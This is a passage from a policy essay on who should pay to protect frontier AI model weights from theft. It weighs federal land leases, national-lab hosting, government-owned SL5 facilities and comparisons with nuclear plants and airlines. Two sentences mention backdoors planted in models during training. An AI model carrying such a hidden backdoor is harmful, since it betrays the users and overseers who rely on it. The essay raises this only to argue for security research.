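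Federal land can save more time where local governments resist data centres. One of the two Oak Ridge sites is exempt from local zoning. Pounds reports that the two counties around Oak Ridge were introducing two-year bans on data centres, though not inside the city. If a company can build only on leased federal land, the lease might save it two years, which would be worth $400 million in the example.

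The market rent should be for land with similar services, which vary widely between sites. Portsmouth already has working power lines, according to Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk*. In Idaho, the department would not share its power network or water rights or provide a fibre connection, so an acre there might be worth little to a developer even rent-free.

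A company that rents federal land below the market rate may face restrictions on Energy Department loans, which can cover up to 80 percent of the cost of eligible energy projects. Suppose the company also wants to build a $1 billion power plant, and an $800 million federal loan would carry an interest rate one percentage point below a bank's. The loan would save it $8 million in the first year, as much as the rent discount saves in ten years, so the company would do better to pay full rent than lose the loan.

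The cost to the government can differ substantially from the value to the company. If patrols already pass the site, covering it might cost only another $5 million over ten years. With the $8 million in lost rent, the government would give up $13 million and receive computing and staff time that costs the company $20 million. If the computing and staff time are worth $20 million to the government, taxpayers gain $7 million even though the company receives a subsidy.

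### Entry, eviction and other costs of a government landlord

The Oak Ridge terms show why a company might hesitate to accept a federal lease. The government can enter at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, and can end the lease under conditions the contract would define. The company cannot transfer or sublet the property without approval. When the lease ends, the company must remove its buildings and restore the land, unless the government chooses to keep the buildings without paying for them.

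A company also has to consider what future administrations might do. Latitude Media reports that since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up their federal leases. State attorneys general and members of Congress dispute its legal power to do so. If courts allow the payments, a later administration could do the same to data centres. Compensation might cover the price of the buildings, but a developer could still lose a year or more moving its work elsewhere.

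A right to enter the building does not include a right to use or copy the models inside, but a lease could grant that separately, for example to let officials test a model before its release. Testing might reveal dangers that outsiders would want to know about, but it could also cause delays for the company, leak its trade secrets and make foreign customers distrust the product. Each additional person with access to the weights creates another way to steal them, so government access also poses a security risk to the public.

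These costs limit what the government can ask for in return. In the table, the company would reject any further security requirement that cost it more than $18 million. Cheap rent gives the government very little room to add requirements. A larger project gives it more, because each month saved is worth more, as in the earlier example of a Special Compute Zone.

### What the fence protects

A leased plot on a federal site may have no armed guards or checkpoints. At Oak Ridge, neither plot has its own security protocols or access restrictions, and the one beside the national laboratory lies outside the laboratory's fence. The company would have to build and pay for any fence the government considered necessary. In the worked example, losing the $20 million of guarding would make the net value of the lease slightly negative.

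The Air Force would try to move a base's fence so that the data centre sat outside it, according to the Air Force Test Center's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers*. Builders and operators would then not have to pass through base security every day. This would make the site cheaper to use, but it would give up much of the protection that might have justified choosing a military base.

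Some of the Oak Ridge terms concern security. Applicants must be American companies under majority domestic ownership and control, and must disclose their foreign connections. The department checks for foreign influence throughout the lease, and the company has 15 business days to report a change in ownership that affects its disclosures. These checks could keep a hostile state from owning the data centre, but they would be much less likely to detect an engineer secretly working for one.

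Other terms protect the government from its tenant. For instance, the tenant may not build structures or carry out activities that weaken the security of the wider site. This is sensible next to a nuclear laboratory, but a tenant could comply fully and still leave its model weights open to theft over the internet.

Even real guards would address only part of the danger. Nevo reproduces a RAND list of nine categories of attack on AI systems. Fences and guards mainly help against one, unauthorised physical access, though they may also keep away spies trying to read the faint electronic signals that computers give off. They do little about stolen passwords, software flaws, tampered equipment or bribed employees, and they don't stop an attacker who can log in from abroad. The categories are not equally likely, so the share of attacks that guards could stop may be higher or lower than a ninth.

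The government guards in the worked example only replaced private ones, so they added no security even against intruders. A host adds more security when it supplies something the company cannot hire, such as a trained armed response force.

Another difficulty is that none of the companies chosen so far to develop the sites (Brookfield, SoftBank and Amentum) is a frontier AI developer. The companies whose weights need protecting would probably be their customers, and might never sign a contract with the government. If the final leases require approval for subletting, as the Oak Ridge terms did, the department could refuse a tenant that did not meet a security standard. The clause would need to cover customers who rent computing as well as those who rent space, because a developer can store its weights in a data centre without leasing any part of the building.

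### Company models on government computers

The government has more control when it hosts a model itself, because it owns the machine and employs or supervises the people who run it. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. The laboratories can keep their most sensitive work on networks that aren't connected to the internet, and many of their staff have security clearances, which a company cannot issue.

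Whether government-hosted computing subsidises an AI company depends on who benefits. If Los Alamos uses its computer to run OpenAI's model for its own research, the government is a customer. If it also gives the company free computing time to improve a commercial product, that time is a subsidy. A million hours on an AI chip that rents for $2 an hour would be worth $2 million. The public could lose more than that if the work displaced research that could only be done on the laboratory's computer.

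The laboratories' data may be worth more to developers than the computing. CSIS notes that the laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can simulate nuclear reactions and weapons effects at scales no one else can match. Such simulations can produce new training data, which developers are running short of. A company that got this data free would receive a valuable subsidy, and its rivals would have reason to demand the same terms.

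In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission to combine these resources on a larger scale. The Energy Department is to build a platform that brings together the laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models, and opens parts of them to outside researchers and companies. The president's order requires the platform to meet federal cybersecurity and supply chain standards, and outside users to be vetted. These rules cover only the platform, not a company's own offices and data centres. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

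Hosting a model at a federal laboratory can make theft slightly more likely, because it creates a second copy to steal. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the weights from the company and a 0.5 percent chance of stealing them from the laboratory. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is about 2.5 percent. Hosting would lower the risk only if the company deleted its own copy or moved it somewhere equally safe, which it is unlikely to do with a model it sells.

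CSIS also warns that as a laboratory's defences improve, attackers have more reason to target a weaker partner company that holds the same data. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts in this way. CSIS recommends keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories and requiring approval for each outside user of the rest.

Housing AI near nuclear work might also deter some attackers. An attempt to steal commercial AI could look like spying on nuclear weapons, and a foreign government might fear a much harsher response. CSIS presents this as both a deterrent and a danger, since the same confusion could escalate a minor theft into a crisis. It is a poor reason to put AI in a nuclear laboratory, because it deters attackers only if they fear a misunderstanding that everyone should want to avoid.

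Some government hosting has little to do with protecting weights. The Institute for Progress suggests that the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power, should host American open models free or cheaply. Anyone can already download these models, so their weights do not need protection from theft. The subsidy would help start-ups and academics use the models, but it should not count as spending on hardening.

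### A secure facility owned by the government

Nevo argues that no existing data centre can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states, and that companies are unlikely to build one without government support. His plan has three stages:

1. The Defense and Energy Departments and CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible. They examine existing buildings that might be converted, and work out the construction requirements, legal powers and ways of running it.
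2. The Defense or Energy Department builds or funds small prototypes that can run finished models but not train large new ones. They test the security technology and train staff.
3. The government and companies build full-scale facilities for tens of billions of dollars. The government owns them, and companies help run them under arrangements like those at the national laboratories. Only vetted people with a need to be there can enter.

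Building a small prototype first makes sense when nobody has built such a facility before. Suppose a prototype costs $500 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a design flaw that would cost $10 billion to fix in the full facility. The prototype would then save $1 billion on average, twice its price, not counting its value to government users.

Nevo also sees the prototypes as places to move models in an emergency, if they turn out after training to be dangerous or strategically important. Moving a model would protect it from later attacks, but would not undo an earlier theft from the developer's ordinary data centre or remove a backdoor planted during training. Protecting a model from the start requires the full facility, or much better security wherever the developer trains it.

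The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends new technical standards for high-security data centres that military and intelligence agencies would use, so that these centres can resist attacks by the most capable states. It also calls for secure computing at the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation so that researchers can work with restricted federal data (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)). Both measures are meant to meet the government's own needs. Developers could later copy the resulting designs, but the measures would not by themselves protect the models that companies train and sell.

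Unlike a land lease, a full SL5 facility would give the government control over the building, the network and the people who enter. But the developer's researchers would still need to use the models, so the facility's security would depend as much on its rules for remote access as on its physical protection. If researchers could connect from their ordinary offices, an attacker could try to steal the weights through the same connection. Requiring them to work on site or wait for approval would slow their research.

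Most of the money would buy chips, power and buildings that developers need anyway, so the size of the subsidy would depend on what the government charged. Suppose a facility costs $50 billion, including $10 billion for additional security. If developers used it for free, they would save the $40 billion that an ordinary data centre would have cost. If they paid the normal price for computing, the government would recover the $40 billion and the public would pay only for the additional security.

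Developers might refuse to pay the normal price, because strict security makes the computing less convenient. If the computing were worth a quarter less to them, the government would have to offer a $10 billion discount, which would double the public cost to $20 billion. The government could avoid the discount by requiring developers to use the facility for their most dangerous models, but developers would have to accept the delays and the loss of independence.

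A single facility would also concentrate risk. The Institute for Progress points out that AI data centres need protection from sabotage as well as theft. If several developers trained their best models in one place, an attacker who could not copy the weights might still halt all their training by cutting the power. Two smaller facilities would reduce that danger, but each would need its own guards, secure network and vetted staff.

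## Whether taxpayers should pay for security at rich AI companies

Most of the public money for port, transit and town security goes to public bodies with tight budgets. A security grant to a frontier AI developer would go to a private company that may hold tens of billions of dollars. People who want taxpayers to help anyway rely on some or all of four premises:

1. A theft would harm the public much more than the company.
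2. Competition punishes the company that spends on security first.
3. Defending against foreign states is the government's duty.
4. Paying companies is faster than regulating them.

Even if all four are true, it does not follow that taxpayers should pay, because the government could order the companies to buy the security themselves.

### Harm to the public

A thief who copied a model's weights could use them against people who had never dealt with the developer, and the developer might hardly suffer. Brundage points out that the public might never learn of a hack, which could then damage national security without the company losing money or reputation.

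The main objection to public funding is that whoever creates a risk should bear its cost. Chemical companies pay for their own storage tanks, and an AI model may be more dangerous than most chemicals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay for the company's security while it keeps the profits.

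Making the company pay also affects which models it builds. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $300 million and bring its customers another $50 million in benefits, but would need $400 million of security to keep spies from stealing it. The developer would not build the model if it had to pay for the security. If taxpayers paid, the developer would build it, and the country would be $50 million worse off.

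Supporters of subsidies can reply that the thief causes the harm, and that cities don't charge jewellers for police patrols, though jewellers do buy their own safes. A more practical reply is that Congress may refuse to pass a mandate, leaving a choice between a subsidy and too little protection. In that case, refusing to pay on principle would leave outsiders exposed even where a subsidy would save them more than it cost, as in the earlier spending model. The harm premise therefore supports a subsidy mainly when the government cannot make the company pay.

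### Competition between developers

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the example of security measures that slow a developer's research by 10 percent. If only one developer adopted them, it might fall behind its rivals, although the country would be better off if all developers did. Anthropic seems to reason similarly about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it would slow its frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

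A mandate solves this problem without public money, because every developer has to accept the same delay. A grant only partly solves it, because it pays for equipment and staff but not for lost time. A company with $68 billion in annual revenue sells about $1.3 billion a week. If strict security cost it one week of sales a year, it would lose about 13 times the price of a $100 million security programme, and a grant for the programme would not cover those lost sales.

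American law does not bind Chinese developers, however, so a mandate could slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals. Aschenbrenner answers that a country working at 90 percent of its former speed would keep most of its lead, which it would lose entirely if rivals stole everything. This is convincing only if the security works, because a rule that slowed research by 10 percent and still let spies in would be worse than no rule.

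If publicly funded tools cut the slowdown from 10 percent to 3 percent, developers would have less reason to resist a mandate, and the country would give up less of its lead.

### Defence against foreign states

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argues that expecting commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state is "a recipe for failure". The government has accepted at least part of the job. In June 2026, President Trump told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

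Money alone might not be enough. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after an all-out private security effort, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project could reduce the chance to below 10%.

Even if the government has a duty to defend AI companies, it does not follow that taxpayers should fund their security. Aschenbrenner thinks some protections can come only from the government, but these are mostly legal powers and expertise, such as intensive vetting of employees, the threat of prison for leaks, and the National Security Agency's knowledge of how states attack. The government could provide these and charge companies for them. ARI, the group that proposed the AI tax credit, argues that no company can defend alone against weaknesses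 shared by several companies' systems. Its remedies include better coordination and information sharing, which cost little compared with paying for each company's defences.

The defence premise is stronger when the government depends on a model. If the armed forces use a model to plan operations, they need it to be secure even if its developer would accept more risk. They can pay for the extra protection as customers and specify what they are buying.

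### Speed

Regulation can be slow. HHS proposed stricter security rules for hospitals at the end of 2024, but its cybersecurity goals for them were still voluntary in October 2026.

Subsidies are not reliably faster than regulations. DHS was slow to pay out the state and local cybersecurity grants, and Intel was still waiting for most of its CHIPS Act money three years after Congress passed the law. A subsidy also requires many of the same decisions as a regulation, including which systems to protect and how to check the work.

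The executive branch can also regulate quickly when it wants to. By October 2026, four months after President Trump ordered a framework for testing AI models, Conner was calling the result a de facto licensing system. The drawback of this speed was that outsiders could not tell which models the unpublished framework covered. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more open process, in which federal agencies would publish hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months. That would be very fast for work involving so many agencies.

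Paying is probably faster for things the government can buy, such as more break-in tests, but it can't do much to speed up a defence that nobody has invented. Nevo estimated in 2025 that the country was years away from being able to protect AI systems against the most capable states, so research has to come first whether the government later pays for installation or requires it.

### What Anthropic can afford

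Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is $68 billion a year if revenue stays at that level. The table compares two security projects with this and other measures of the company's finances.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | $100 million yearly programme | $20 billion secure facility |
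|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $68 billion | 0.15% | 29% |
| Annualised adjusted operating profit | about $10 billion | 1% | 196% |
| Cash, short-term investments and available credit | $146.6 billion | 0.07% | 14% |
| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion | 0.01% | 2% |

*The adjusted profit leaves out stock-based pay and charges for charitable donations.*

Anthropic could easily afford the yearly programme. Its reported operating loss of $567 million for the quarter would have been an operating profit of about $1.4 billion without $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, enough to pay for six years of the programme.

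The facility is a more serious expense. Anthropic has the cash for it. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it has promised to spend about 13 years' worth of its current revenue, mostly on computing and infrastructure. If its growth slowed sharply, it might have trouble meeting those commitments even without the facility.

Much of the $20 billion would also replace computing that Anthropic would otherwise buy elsewhere. If additional security made up a fifth of the cost, as in the earlier example of a $50 billion facility, it would cost $4 billion. Spread over five years, that is $800 million a year, or 1.2 percent of current revenue. Anthropic could probably afford that too, although a smaller developer could not.

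A company that can afford a security programme may still have no financial reason to pay for it. A $100 million programme that saves the company an expected $60 million is a bad investment even if the company has $100 billion in the bank. A subsidy could change its decision, but so could a mandate, and the company's wealth makes the mandate easier to justify.

Wealth can also give a company more reason to protect itself. If a theft would reduce its value by $50 billion, a $100 million security programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by 0.2 percentage points. A very valuable developer therefore has good reason to buy basic security itself, and a grant would probably replace money it would have spent anyway. Public money at such a company is best spent on defences that are worth far more to the country than to shareholders.

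### Gains to shareholders and incumbents

Shareholders gain even when a subsidy adds security, because the new defences also protect the company's own property. In the earlier spending model, the eight-ninths match costs the public $25.8 million and reduces the company's combined spending and expected losses by $12.4 million, so the owners' gain equals nearly half of what the public spends.

An all-or-nothing payment would barely benefit the owners, but the government would have to base it on the company's costs, which the company has an incentive to exaggerate. The government could recover some of the money by taking shares in return, but it would then have a stake in the company's profits.

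A subsidy can also strengthen the companies that already lead the market. Arnold presents this as an advantage, calling security spending a "strategic co-investment" that would help the leading developers financially. An unsubsidized rival would have to match their security with its own money or explain to customers why its models were less safe.

A mandate can also favour rich AI companies, because much of the cost of security is fixed. A requirement that costs $100 million would take 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with $200 million in sales. Avoiding subsidies is therefore not enough to keep competition fair. Arnold's own proposal would reduce the problem by leaving low-risk models unregulated and reserving the strictest rules for the most dangerous ones, so most start-ups would not face the full cost.

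### How nuclear plants, defence contractors and airlines divide the bill

American nuclear plants pay for their own guards, who must be able to deter heavily armed attackers with military-style training. The American Action Forum, a think tank, reported an estimate of about 9,000 security staff across the industry, or roughly 140 per plant. The plants employed 5,190 of them directly, and those employees together earned about $272 million a year. Doug Walters of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote in reply to a March 2010 article that plants had spent $2 billion on security since September 2001.

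New rules can add to the cost of security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that one revision of its security requirements would cost nuclear plants a total of $115.7 million at first and $38.7 million a year afterwards. The owners had to pay this themselves or recover it from their customers.

The NRC exempts reactor owners from defending against attacks by an enemy of the United States, which lowers their security costs but gives them no public money. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors at the time, adopted this rule in 1967, shortly after deciding in a licensing case that nothing in the law suggested Congress wanted it to consider enemy attack. The government contributes its own defence effort, which DHS coordinates outside the plant boundary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*.

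A similar division for AI might make developers pay for protection up to SL3, which covers organised criminals and insiders, and make the government responsible for SL4 and SL5. This boundary is much harder to draw than the nuclear one. The air force can stop a bomber without entering a nuclear plant, but a foreign spy may reach a model through the developer's network, staff or suppliers, and the government could not stop that spy without working inside the company. Copying only the nuclear exemption would be dangerous because it would excuse developers from defending against the attackers most likely to succeed.

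Federal contracting rules, by contrast, generally let defence contractors include the cost of guards and other plant protection in what they charge under cost-based contracts. If the Pentagon provides 80 percent of a contractor's business, it pays for roughly 80 percent of the company's shared security. Taxpayers get weapons or services in return, and the contract can specify how the company must protect them.

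The government would pay for very little of an AI developer's general security through contract prices. If a company earned $1 billion of its $68 billion revenue from the government, the government's share of a $100 million security programme would be about $1.5 million. Contract pricing suits a separate system that the developer builds for the armed forces, because the government can then pay for all of that system's protection.

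Airline security policy combines a mandate, grants and a fee. After the September 11 attacks, the US government ordered airlines to install stronger cockpit doors and gave them grants towards the cost. These grants were easier to justify than most because the work was urgent, every airline needed much the same product, and the attacks had badly damaged the industry's finances. Only the argument about urgency applies well to AI developers, which are raising record sums.

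Passengers help pay for airport screening through a fee of $5.60 on each one-way trip. AI developers could pay a similar levy into a fund for shared security research. A levy of 0.5 percent of revenue would collect $340 million a year from Anthropic alone, and customers would probably bear some of it through higher prices. The levy would answer the complaint that taxpayers are helping the rich, and it would pay for research that no single company wants to fund.

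### Four policies for AI

| Policy | Premises it depends on | Who pays at first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy and no mandate | None | Developers | Ignores most of the harm to outsiders |
| Mandate alone | Harm and competition | Developers | Cannot require defences that do not exist |
| Public funding of shared research only | Harm, plus defence where the work needs secret knowledge | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Developers may not use the results |
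| Early payments, later penalties | Harm, competition and speed, plus defence if the payments cover protection against states | Taxpayers | Pays for planned work, and the penalties may never come |

It is reasonable for the government to do nothing only if the losses a developer would itself suffer from an attack give it enough reason to protect its weights. That may be true for defences against ordinary criminals, who threaten customer data and trade secrets as well as weights. It is much less plausible for sabotage or theft by a foreign state, especially if the developer might never discover the attack.

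A mandate fits the first two premises best. It makes developers account for harm to the public and stops any of them from gaining an advantage by spending less. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would add independent examiners inside the companies and penalties for companies that hid known risks. The government would still need to pay for the examiners, and good ones might be as hard to hire as good security engineers.

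Nuclear regulation shows how a security mandate can weaken. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security on the 15th Anniversary of 9/11* accused the Nuclear Energy Institute of pressing the NRC to ease its security inspections and enforcement because plants were struggling to compete with cheap natural gas. The group is a long-standing critic of the industry, but the incentive it describes is real. AI developers would have a similar incentive if a price war cut their profits.

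The case for publicly funding shared research depends least on assumptions about what a rich company would do with public money, because most of the results would not exist otherwise. In advice on the government's research plans, the think tank IAPS (2025) recommended that federal work on model security and other topics fill gaps that companies overlook. Research alone does not ensure that anyone installs the results. Brundage suggests that the government could announce that it will consider certain security features when awarding future contracts, which would encourage suppliers to add them without a direct subsidy.

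Government-funded research and a mandate work well together, because a mandate alone might require something nobody can buy or set too weak a standard. The government could fund the development of a secure access system, test it at two or three companies, and then require it for the most dangerous models. Developers would pay for installation.

Early payments with later penalties, the approach proposed for hospitals, would suit rich AI developers less well. Medicare can threaten hospitals because it already pays them large sums, but most of a large developer's revenue may come from private customers, so the government would have to fine the developer or restrict its sales instead. A $50 million fine would equal less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. A fine of 1 percent of yearly revenue, about $680 million, would far exceed the $100 million cost of a security programme, so Anthropic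 would comply even without the early payment.

The payment might still get the work done a year or two sooner, which could matter a great deal if a dangerous model were about to appear. The government should then pay only for work the company finishes before the deadline, and pay less the later it finishes. The penalty would also be hard to enforce against a company whose models the armed forces used every day, because suspending its sales would hurt the government too.

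The best remaining case for subsidising a rich developer arises when the country wants a very expensive defence before any company does. A secure facility could qualify if taxpayers covered only the additional $4 billion for security and the developer paid for the rest. If the law later required everyone to have the same protection, the reason for the subsidy would largely disappear.

### Smaller developers

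Thieves will want a dangerous model regardless of its developer's revenue. A small developer with such a model therefore needs roughly the same protection as a large one, but has far less money to buy it. The harm premise applies to both, but the objection that the company can pay for its own security applies mainly to the large one. Subsidies also tend to make the most difference when the recipient is short of cash.

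Revenue alone is a poor test of need. A start-up with $200 million in sales might also have $5 billion from investors. A $100 million security programme would cost half its revenue but only 2 percent of its cash. Another start-up might belong to one of the world's largest technology companies. A grant programme should also count cash and the resources of any parent company, because otherwise it will subsidise some very rich owners.

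Small developers also don't have to build all their security themselves. If five of them each needed a $100 million secure system, they would need $500 million in total. A cloud company might be able to protect all five in one facility for $200 million, and the government could pay part of their fees. This would cost less than five separate grants, but one successful break-in could expose several companies' models.

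Brundage recommends publishing worked examples of how to secure common types of model on common chips, which would be especially useful to developers that cannot afford large security teams. IAPS also thinks developers of open-source models need public research. These developers need to make sure nobody has hidden a backdoor in a model before release, even though they don't need to guard against theft of the weights they publish.

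The principle that whoever creates a risk should pay for it also applies to start-ups. If a start-up can't afford to protect a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, the cheapest way to protect the public may be for the start-up not to build it. A grant makes sense only if the public benefits of having another developer, such as lower prices or better research, justify both the cost of the security and the remaining risk.
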